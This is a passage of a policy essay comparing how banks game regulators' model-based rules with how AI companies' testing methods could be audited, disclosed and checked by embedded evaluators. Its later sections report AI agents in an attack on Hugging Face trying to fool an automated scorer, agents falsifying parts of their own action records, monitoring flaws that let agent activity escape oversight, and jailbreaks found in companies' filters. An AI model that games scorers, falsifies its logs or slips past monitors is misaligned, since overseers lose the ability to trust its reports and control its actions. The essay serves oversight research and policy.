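| 1% | €7.4 million |
| 0.5% | €5.6 million |
| 0.25% | €4.0 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's probability of default from 1% to 0.5% cuts its capital requirement by €1.8 million, or about a quarter, even if the borrower is as likely to default as before. Halving the estimate again cuts the remaining requirement by 29%, so optimistic estimates bring proportionally larger reductions for borrowers who already look safe.

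Supervisors knew that banks would be tempted, so they reviewed the models before approving them. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how this worked in Germany. A bank sent its supervisor a plan listing the groups of loans it would move to the new system, and when. For each group, it had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. The supervisor examined the model and delayed approval if the results were poor or the bank had too little data. After approval, the bank had to check the model every year and correct it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults. Many banks now have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors have to monitor them all.

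### German banks' optimistic estimates

Behn and colleagues studied company loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample applied to use their own models, but these were the largest banks and made about half the loans.

Because approval came in stages, a company might borrow from two of these banks, one with an approved model for that kind of loan and the other still waiting for it. Both banks had to estimate the company's chance of defaulting within a year, but only the first bank's estimate affected its required capital. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected required capital, enough to reduce it by 12.5% to 17.5%.

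The estimates were also too low. Banks using approved models put the average chance of default at 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the required capital on these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Germany's recession in 2008 and 2009, which could have made even unbiased forecasts look optimistic, does not seem to fully explain the gap. The gap continued through the recovery, and the same banks did not underestimate defaults on loans whose models were still waiting for approval. They also charged more interest on the loans with approved models (8.8% on average, against 7.9%), which suggests that they knew these borrowers were riskier. The underestimates were largest for apparently safe companies and for banks short of capital, where low estimates saved the most.

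None of this required anyone to falsify a number. Banks didn't normally lower a loan's existing estimate when it moved to the new system. But default rates exceeded estimates by more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and one point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law.

The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, so the supervisors hadn't simply approved bad models. A model can rank every borrower correctly and still underestimate every borrower's probability of default, and a reviewer impressed by the ranking may miss that error. Similarly, an AI evaluation might correctly show that one AI model is more dangerous than another while understating how dangerous both are.

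Banks with more freedom to make their own estimates had capital requirements that were further out of line with their losses. These banks estimated both the chance of default and how much they would lose, while others estimated only the chance of default and used standard values for everything else. Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler rules might work better, though they don't weigh the harm against any benefits, such as more lending. There may be other explanations for the low estimates, but whichever is right, banks ended up with less protection against losses than the regulators had intended.

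### Checking forecasts against trading losses

Banks use another set of models for trading in shares, bonds and currencies. These models usually estimate value-at-risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators multiply a ten-day version of this figure by at least three to set the required capital.

Trading produces a profit or loss every day, so regulators can compare it with the bank's forecast, a check they call backtesting. They count exceptions, or days when the loss exceeded the reported value-at-risk. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in the green zone and keeps the multiplier of three. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, with a higher multiplier and closer supervision. At ten, it enters the red zone and the multiplier reaches four. Backtesting adds an outcome check to a method that regulators have already approved.

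Suppose a bank's honest ten-day figure would be $100 million, which requires $300 million of capital. If the bank understates all its figures by a fifth, it reports $80 million and needs only $240 million. If its trading results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed the understated daily figure on about 3.1% of days, or eight days in a 250-day trading year. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75, and 3.75 × $80 million is $300 million. The penalty brings the bank back to the capital it should have held all along, but only after it has benefited from holding less.

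The delay is most valuable to a bank that is short of capital now and hopes to raise it more cheaply later. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested this with reports from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher value-at-risk, so a bank that reports honestly should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter however much risk it takes. The actual average was 0.54, which on its own gives no sign of under-reporting.

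The average number of exceptions (days when a bank's trading loss exceeded its own risk estimate) hid a link to bank capital. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, after adjusting for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit all of them at once. Begley and colleagues found a stronger link when the whole financial system was under stress, so banks' reported risk figures were least informative when regulators needed them most.

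A bank hit by losses may simply have had a bad model. To distinguish this from deliberate underreporting of risk, Begley and colleagues compared banks just below and just above the line between the green and yellow zones. Those just above it were already under closer supervision, so they had less to lose from further exceptions, and they had almost five times as many in the next quarter as those just below. A bank with five exceptions may have a somewhat worse model than a bank with four, but such a large jump is hard to explain by model quality alone.

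The banks may have understated their risk through their assumptions about how much markets would move. Reported risk normally rises after a volatile period, but it rose less when banks were short of capital. An outsider reading about any single assumption could find it reasonable.

Backtesting still has practical effects. After the market turmoil in spring 2025, the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more capital against trading losses, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. The Fed could do this because of the bank's backtesting exceptions (days when losses exceeded the model's forecast), without having to prove dishonesty.

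### A floor under the models

The other correction works even if no one detects a mistake. Under the revised Basel III standards of 2017, a bank that uses its own models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the standard weights, and must use a total of at least 72.5% of the standard figure. If the standard figure is €100 billion and the bank's models produce €50 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, the capital it needs rises from €4 billion to €5.8 billion, and an even lower model estimate would not reduce that amount.

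The European Union began applying the floor in 2025 at 50%, raised it to 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for certain loans after that. The United Kingdom plans to start in January 2027 and reach the full level in 2030. The United States has had a different and in some ways stricter floor since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, because its largest banks have to meet the standard requirement in full even if their models produce a lower figure. American regulators proposed in 2023 to stop banks using their own models for loans, but never finalised the proposal.

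A capital floor makes gaming less rewarding but also makes capital requirements less accurate. A bank with very safe loans has to hold more capital than its risks justify, and it may respond by making riskier loans that carry the same standard risk weight, a problem Basel II was supposed to solve.

### Control reports under Sarbanes-Oxley

Banks disclose information about their models mostly to supervisors, but section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies to report publicly on a process. Congress passed the act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404(a), managers must assess each year whether the company's internal controls, such as requiring two people to approve a payment, are good enough to produce reliable accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on the controls too. Managers can't call the controls effective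 if they find even one material weakness, which is a flaw serious enough that a significant error could get through.

Requiring companies to report weaknesses in their financial controls should give investors an early warning, because a weak process is visible before anyone finds a wrong number. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) tested this on companies that had corrected their published accounts, where the errors came from control weaknesses that already existed at publication. Only 32.4% had reported a weakness at the time. The rest, with their auditors' agreement, had called their controls effective, and the share that reported a weakness fell over time.

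Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money from investors, or if they paid their auditor more for other services. Companies were more likely to report one if their auditor did more audit work. The effect of the fees for other services resembles that of the conflict of interest in Gujarat's pollution audits.

Every company in this sample had already failed, so the study leaves out companies that found a weakness because of section 404 and fixed it before it caused an error. The 32.4% is therefore not an overall success rate for the law. But GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, cites similar, more recent evidence. In a 2023 study, auditors had given an adverse opinion on controls at 34% of companies that later corrected their accounts. At the other 66%, they had approved the controls and changed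 their opinion only after the problem became public.

Enforcement may have made companies less willing to report. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, a later paper by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134, about one in five, had reported weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News. The study found no sign that the authorities punished companies for failing to report, even where the errors looked intentional. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to be penalised. One possible reason is that they couldn't later claim ignorance. A lawyer who read the study could reasonably advise a client to report fewer weaknesses.

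The best evidence for the audit requirement comes from small companies that are exempt from it. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. However, some of them failed to disclose weaknesses in their controls and left them unfixed, which reduced their operating performance by an estimated $719 million. The undisclosed weaknesses also delayed a $935 million fall in their market value. The shares would have fallen anyway, so this is a different kind of loss, but investors who bought in the meantime paid too much. On these figures, the audits would have been worth more than they cost, and some of the benefit would have come from fixing weaknesses rather than disclosing them.

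Other evidence is less favourable. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, extended the exemption from the internal control audit to more companies with low revenues. In *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues compared the newly exempt companies with companies just above the revenue limit. They found no evidence that controls or accounts got worse, and few exempt companies chose to pay for the audit. Low uptake doesn't prove that the audit is worthless, since many of its benefits go to investors rather than to the managers who decide whether to buy it.

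Simple comparisons of correction rates don't settle whether the audit reduces errors either. GAO reports that from 2014 to 2016, 2.5% of companies exempt because of their small size made significant corrections each year, compared with 2.7% of companies in the next size group, which had to have the audit. Young companies with a separate exemption had a rate of 4.0%, but they might make more mistakes with or without the audit. A low correction rate can also mean that nobody has found the errors yet.

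In May 2026 the SEC proposed limiting the audit to the largest public companies (*Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*, 2026). The SEC acknowledges that the audit makes managers' statements about controls more reliable, but it wants to reduce the cost of being a public company. It estimates that the exemption would cover 80.8% of public companies but only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) supports simpler rules but objects that the change would make a temporary concession for new companies the norm. Limiting audits to the largest firms would lose less in AI than in finance, because the largest AI firms build most of the frontier models.

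### Should the regulator publish its own model?

The Federal Reserve also tests large banks with its own models. Each year it publishes a scenario for an imaginary recession, with figures for variables such as unemployment and house prices, and calculates how much each bank would lose. These stress tests help set the banks' required capital. For years the Fed described its models only in general terms, so a bank knew the scenario but couldn't work out its own result.

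The economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams set out the case for secrecy, and its limits, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. Every model gets some risks wrong. Suppose the Fed's model predicts that one kind of mortgage will lose 4% in a recession and another 6%, when in fact both will lose 6%. If the Fed publishes the model, banks have a reason to buy the first kind, and those that do will lose more in a recession than the test predicts. Many banks may buy the same mortgages and get into trouble together.

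Secrecy can also discourage useful lending, because a bank that can't predict its result may fear failing the test. Leitner and Williams show that the regulator can reduce this fear by making a secret test easier to pass. But under some conditions, such as when a capital shortage would do little damage, the regulator does better by revealing part of its model.

A published model can also become outdated. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that backed a large share of American mortgages, published its stress test in full. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that the regulator had left the model's estimates unchanged while the mortgage market changed, so the test badly underestimated defaults. Both companies still passed the test in 2008, shortly before the government took control of them.

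Banks have long objected to the Fed's secrecy about its stress tests. In December 2024 several banking and business groups sued, arguing that the Fed was setting binding requirements through models that the public had never had a chance to comment on. In October 2025 the Fed released documentation of its models and proposed to publish them, seek comments before making major changes to them, and consult the public on each year's scenario. Supporters said that outside experts would find mistakes and that banks could plan around more predictable requirements. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had led its bank supervision, voted against the proposal. He argued that banks would adjust to the published models and that the tests would become too rigid to pick up new dangers.

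In February 2026 the Fed settled that year's stress-test scenario but kept banks' existing stress-test requirements in place until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models first. It will take some years to find out whether banks respond by buying assets whose risks the models underestimate. The German evidence makes Barr's worry seem well founded, but the banks' lawyers have a point that a regulator shouldn't impose costs by a formula that nobody can challenge. Publishing a model only after the test would partly meet that objection, provided the regulator changed the model enough before the next test.

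### What AI oversight can borrow from banking

The banking evidence counts against the claim that methods are hard to game. German supervisors had the documents, the staff and the power to refuse approval, but banks' risk estimates were still too low. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies and their auditors often approved controls that were already failing. Companies had less room to mislead when something other than their judgement constrained them, such as a trading loss or a fixed minimum.

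Method disclosure made the figures easier to check. Behn and colleagues could compare forecasts with defaults because banks had to report an estimate for every large loan, and backtesting is possible only because a bank states its forecast in advance. Supervisors could establish that a bank had a model and used it, but they needed data on actual defaults to learn that its estimates were too optimistic.

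The evidence on risk reduction is weaker than the evidence on gaming. Capital requirements based on banks' own models gave less protection than intended, and studies disagree about whether audits of controls improve accounts. Ge and colleagues' estimate of the cost of unfixed problems is probably the best sign that checking a method can prevent harm, but it concerns small companies' accounts.

Banks can test their risk forecasts against about 250 trading results a year and regular loan defaults, but there is almost no data for testing forecasts of catastrophic AI risk. Developers could still backtest predictions about smaller risks. For example, a company could state before a release how often it expects users to get past its safeguards, and a regulator could compare that figure with a sample of real use. A company that was repeatedly too optimistic would have to add a bigger safety margin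 to its later estimates.

This would be useful, but a good record on small failures would be weak evidence about large ones. Between 2002 and 2006, the banks in Begley and colleagues' study averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter, far fewer than their models predicted. The average for the next three years, which included the financial crisis, was 1.52.

The capital floor is easier to copy in AI regulation because it doesn't require a record of losses. A law could require every frontier developer to protect its model weights to a fixed standard and keep certain safeguards on during dangerous tests, whatever the company's own evaluations found. Some harmless models would get more protection than they needed, just as some safe banks hold more capital than they need.

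## Who can check a testing method, and who should see it

Outsiders checking an AI company's testing method face a problem similar to the one the German supervisors had when they couldn't tell from a bank's documents that its risk estimates were too low. Outsiders can read the company's description of a test, confirm that the company followed it, rerun the test, or judge whether it was the right test. Each of these checks generally requires more access than the one before, and the American state laws give the public only enough access for the first.

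### What each check requires

If a company publishes an account of the novice study on biological weapons, an outsider needs a clear description and some knowledge of the subject to read it critically. A biologist might notice that the novices had only two days, which is probably too little time for the model's help to make much difference. But the biologist has to trust that the account is true.

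To confirm that the company followed its method, a checker needs records that companies don't normally publish, such as computer logs, completed grading sheets and messages about what to do with an awkward result. Interviewing the staff who ran the study also helps, because they may know about shortcuts that nobody wrote down.

Rerunning a test requires access to the model. In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the tester examine all of the model's internal activity and train it further.

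Black-box access is enough to rerun most benchmarks, but testers need the exact version that the company tested, with the same safeguards and enough capacity for many runs. They also need time. The evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. UK AISI advises evaluators to report enough detail for others to replicate their results, but a detailed report doesn't help much without the model. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to older versions.

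The hardest thing to check is whether the company chose the right test. ISED separates whether the test measures what it is supposed to from whether its conditions resemble those in which people will use the model. A checker needs to know why the company chose the test and often has to try a different one. For some dangers, trying a different test may require white-box access, because further training can bring out abilities that prompts don't.

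Governments have already done some checking of this kind. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the filters that block harmful requests. The testers found several weaknesses, including jailbreaks that worked on almost any request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. The testers would probably have missed these weaknesses if they had only rerun the companies' own tests, which the companies had presumably run already.

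### What an Illinois auditor will check

California and New York don't require independent audits, as the law firm Cooley points out. But the Illinois General Assembly requires every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year from 2028. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety.

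The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company published. To protect its secrets, the company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency reports, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe how the auditor did the work and list any conflicts of interest. The company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

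The auditor checks compliance with a section that covers more than the framework. The section also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and allows only necessary redactions, so an auditor could object to a misleading press release or an unjustified redaction. But the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The auditor may look at the company's procedures for handling incidents, because the framework has to describe them, but doesn't clearly have to check whether the company reported each incident to the state.

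The larger gap is that a company can comply with its framework and still test badly. If the framework promises a novice study before each major release, the auditor can confirm that the study took place and that managers considered the result. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to ask whether a study of twenty novices was large enough. The audit of the cantaloupe farm failed in a similar way.

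*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the audit but calls it "relatively modest" for this reason. It also cites a company's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" as a promise that no auditor could test. A company could keep that promise without ever consulting an expert. The centre wants other states to set standards for what counts as an adequate framework.

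An audit of compliance would still be useful. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an auditor with access to OpenAI's logs could have looked into the failings that California's attorney general now alleges. But the annual audit might have come at the wrong time, because companies change their models and safeguards much more often than once a year. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after 5.1.

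### Evaluators with desks at the company

Some evaluators have recently had much more access than the Illinois Act guarantees. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues argued that independent evaluators should have roughly the access of an employee who assesses the same risks. The evaluators would normally work in the company's offices, use its computers, talk to its staff and read its internal documents. The paper focuses on how companies use models internally, which outsiders can hardly study remotely.

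It draws on two trials by METR. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. One was a flaw in how the software labelled agents' activity, which let some of that activity escape monitoring. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another of the weaknesses within a day.

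The second trial followed the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clarify how it had compiled the data and once to fill gaps that the evaluators had criticised. They read more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. The volume meant they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They couldn't query the research model that took part in the attack or examine OpenAI's infrastructure data directly.

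In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR concluded that the agents in the attack were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing them on tasks that turned out to be impossible. The usual account had been that they were trying to get the answers to their test.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. All the falsification it saw was on a small scale, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to confirm a company's account from its logs, because the logs may be wrong even if the company is honest. An auditor would need to know which records the models could alter, and would ideally rely on the others.

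OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the evaluators to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives the starting date as June 26, but nearly all the records it read were from July 7 or later. Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The evaluators could therefore explain how the agents organised the attack, but they weren't asked to find out why staff had resumed testing after several warnings.

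OpenAI also had a lot of control over what the evaluators published. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The evaluators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, which allowed them to quote 30 publicly. They paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the first page of the public report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

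METR had more freedom with a broader report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which the companies let it publish without their approval. The report included findings from the March trial. METR still left some supporting context out of the report without marking each omission.

Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments proposes stronger terms. Evaluators would work at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether a removal affected their conclusions. Serious problems that the company left unresolved would go to its board and, eventually, to a government body.

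The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a company block publication of the findings, as long as the public was told that the review had taken place. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part. But readers could easily mistake a bare statement that a review took place for a clean result, and the companies with the worst findings would be the most likely to use the clause.

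The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised ongoing access. In October, METR's *Updates* reported that one employee from METR and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

So far, the companies have agreed to all of this voluntarily. If reviews require a company's invitation, the company can wait to request one until it expects a good result. Banking and nuclear regulators don't need an invitation. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant, and bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. These regulators can also act on what they find, which matters because the inspections at Boar's Head showed that having inspectors present isn't enough.

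### When access depends on goodwill

METR didn't take payment from OpenAI for its investigation, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate, because it needed them for the work. METR depends most on access. In a footnote, it acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. That concern affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions.

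Paying evaluators from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, wouldn't solve this problem on its own, because the company could still refuse them access. A legal right of access would help more, because evaluators who could return next year regardless of what they reported this year would have less reason to be lenient.

The Illinois Act requires the company to give an auditor access, but it lets the company choose the auditor. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. It's also unclear whether the ban on financial interests would stop the auditor from selling the company other services. Assigning auditors at random would remove much of the temptation to be lenient, though it works better when there are many auditors.

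Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between companies, requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest, and making them wait before they take a job with a company they assessed or one of its competitors. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. The drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems, and knowledge of those systems made the March trial productive. Charnock and colleagues also argue against excluding everyone with past ties to a developer, since too few people would be left.

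### The supply of auditors and the size of agencies

Technology trade groups opposed the Illinois audit partly because there were no certified auditors, established audit methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU centre replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will create demand for the missing expertise. The reply seems right about checking compliance, which accountants and cybersecurity firms already do in other fields. It is less convincing about judging whether a dangerous-capability test was any good, because few people can do that and AI companies want to hire many of them.

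Twelve companies published or updated a frontier framework in 2025. Giving each two resident evaluators, the minimum number of resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, would take 24 people. More would be needed, because no two people know enough about biology, computer security and model training to assess everything, and evaluators would need replacements when they rotated. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so money may not be the main constraint.

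The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, but exempts those who search early and can't find any. This exemption is sensible while evaluators are scarce, though it also gives developers a reason not to search very hard.

Regulators have the same problem. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, about one for each company that the AI Office questioned in August. It will probably have to concentrate on a few models and rely on outside evaluators for much of the rest. In Illinois, the reports go to the Attorney General and to an emergency management agency, which has little reason to employ experts on elicitation. New York and Illinois charge large developers to help pay for administering their laws, so the agencies could hire such experts.

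A small agency can still use detailed records if it reads them selectively. The AI Office could pick three tests a year and examine them thoroughly, without telling companies in advance which ones. That would work only if companies had to keep full records of every test.

### Would methods give too much away?

Opponents of method disclosure have several different secrets in mind, and they don't all justify the same amount of secrecy.

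The most serious worry is that describing a biological or cybersecurity test could help someone cause harm. A complete protocol might name a pathogen and the steps that novices found difficult, or explain how testers got past a safeguard. This is a good reason not to publish the protocol but a weaker one for keeping it from a regulator, though every additional reader adds some risk. SecureBio, which writes biological tests, reserves the right to refuse an evaluation if protections against misuse are inadequate, and publishes its own reports where public disclosure is appropriate.

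Evaluators can also have security breaches, through carelessness or bad luck. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to models that were already public, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they got no sensitive information. Having evaluators read the most dangerous material at the company's offices would avoid some of this risk, because the material would never leave.

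Models may also learn from what companies publish. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues mention that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) could use details of its safeguards to evade them. A company can say publicly that it monitors its agents, and how often the monitor catches planted misbehaviour, without publishing the monitor's instructions.

Contamination from published test questions is easier to prevent, because readers can learn the number of questions, their subject, how the testers graded them and how well experts scored without seeing the questions themselves. A company can release one harmless example and publish the rest when it retires the test. Regulators and auditors can see the full set immediately, as long as they keep it off the internet.

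Trade secrets are harder to assess from outside, because only the company knows which details are valuable. A competitor could learn something from the tools and prompts that bring out a model's best performance, or from how much computing power a company uses for its internal models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues suggest that companies publish high-level summaries of such information, or wait until after a model's release to publish, and give the details to regulators and trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. These arrangements would answer most of the objection. The researchers acknowledge that they wouldn't help a company whose real concern was that a regulator might dislike what it saw.

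Legal liability gives companies another reason not to disclose. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. The fear is realistic, since a federal court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Unlike the other objections, this one also applies to confidential disclosure, because a court can order an auditor to produce an unpublished document. A company might respond by asking its auditor to write less down. But if an audit finds that a company misled the public, victims' ability to use that finding in court is a weak argument against the audit.

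### Compelled speech and xAI's lawsuit

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, so the First Amendment limits what the law can require. Lawfare, a legal news site, describes three standards that courts apply to such laws. The most lenient comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer whose advertisement didn't mention that clients who lost might owe court costs. Under that standard, the government can require businesses to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Intermediate scrutiny is harder for the government to satisfy, and laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, the toughest standard.

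The closest AI case concerns training data. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary, covering 12 topics, of the data they used. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled its speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

The judge found that xAI was unlikely to succeed on its trade secret claims as filed, according to Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The company hadn't identified its secrets specifically enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. A developer that objected to disclosing its testing methods would presumably have to identify its secrets specifically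 too, and could fare better than xAI if it did.

The judge treated the summary as commercial speech because it helps people decide whether to use a model, in a part of the decision quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). He applied intermediate scrutiny and thought California would probably win, but Lawfare reports that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually prevail.

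xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a brief filed in July, urges the court to use the lenient *Zauderer* test. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) presents another brief from that month, which argues that companies have too much control over what the public can learn about their AI systems. At the time, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a ruling by the end of the year.

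Some earlier cases are less favorable to disclosure requirements. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The same year, it ruled against a requirement that online businesses write reports on how their products might harm children. The court held that the First Amendment could apply even though those reports would stay confidential. It relied on a 2021 Supreme Court decision against a rule that made charities name their major donors to the state.

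So the compelled-speech objection remains even when a company reports only to the government. It probably depends more on what the company must say than on who receives the report. The number of attempts in a test, the model version and the computing budget are facts about a product. A company's opinion on whether a catastrophic risk is acceptable looks more like the reports on harm to children. A law that asked for a detailed account of testing might therefore be safer in court than one that asked the company to judge its own model. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) similarly warns that drafting choices matter more than many policymakers assume.

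The reasoning in the xAI case also fits released models better than internal ones. If only a company's staff use a model, no customers would benefit from the information. A court would need another justification, such as protecting the public from the model escaping or being stolen.

### What each reader could see

Most of these objections count against publishing everything and leave room for giving different readers different amounts. A reasonable division might look like this.

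| | Public | Regulator | Auditor or embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test design | Purpose, size, grading method, time and budget, with a harmless example | Full protocol and a sample of questions | All questions, grading instructions and earlier drafts |
| Results | Scores behind each safety claim, with the number of attempts and margin of error | Results of every run | Transcripts, logs and interviews with staff |
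| Model | The released product | Controlled access for the regulator's own tests | The exact version tested, with safeguards off where necessary |
| Safeguards | What they are meant to stop and how well they did in tests | Known weaknesses and plans to fix them | The working systems |
| Outside review | Findings, with every redaction marked | Unredacted report | Company's replies and evidence of fixes |

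The public column matters even though it contains the least information. Outside experts have found problems in published system cards that regulators might have missed, and customers can't respond to information they never see. A regulator could also get too close to the companies it supervises, and outsiders are more likely to notice if they have some of the information the regulator has.

Illinois departs from this division. The auditor sees the unredacted material, but the company has to send the state only the redacted report and can keep its redactions even when officials ask to see the report. The state is therefore entitled to little more of the audit than the public is. But the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. Giving officials the full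 report from the start would make better use of that exemption.

The redaction rules in California and Illinois are fairly careful. A company may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But these rules cover only documents the law already requires, so a company that writes a two-sentence summary has nothing to redact.

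California, New York and Illinois will soon receive separate reports about the same few companies. If their agencies could share them, an expert in New York might notice that a company had described an incident differently in Illinois. The Illinois Act lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", but doesn't mention agencies in other states. A sharing agreement would also have to keep the copies confidential, because a report that is confidential in Illinois could become public in a state whose records law had no matching exemption.

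## Setting an outcome target and leaving the method to the company

Governments could set a limit on risk and let each company decide how to stay below it, which would avoid some of these arguments about who reads a company's testing records. The best argument for this is democratic, since a government would then decide how much risk the public bears. A law that only requires companies to describe their methods doesn't set how safe a model must be. California, New York and Illinois let each developer choose its own danger thresholds, which leaves the level of risk largely up to the developer.

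In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield (2026) calls this a democratic deficit and links it to a technical one. There is no established science for measuring AI risks or reliably reducing them, so officials can't write detailed test requirements, and they leave the job to industry. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" to address both deficits.

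### Private regulators with public targets

In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome for each kind of risk. For biological weapons, the outcome might be that a model doesn't make a non-state group more likely to develop such a weapon than existing non-AI tools do. The government licenses several private regulators, which compete for customers and turn the outcome into specific tests and requirements. Every developer must hire one of these regulators and stay in good standing with it. If a private regulator's methods fail to deliver the outcome, the government can take away its licence and its customers can move to a rival.

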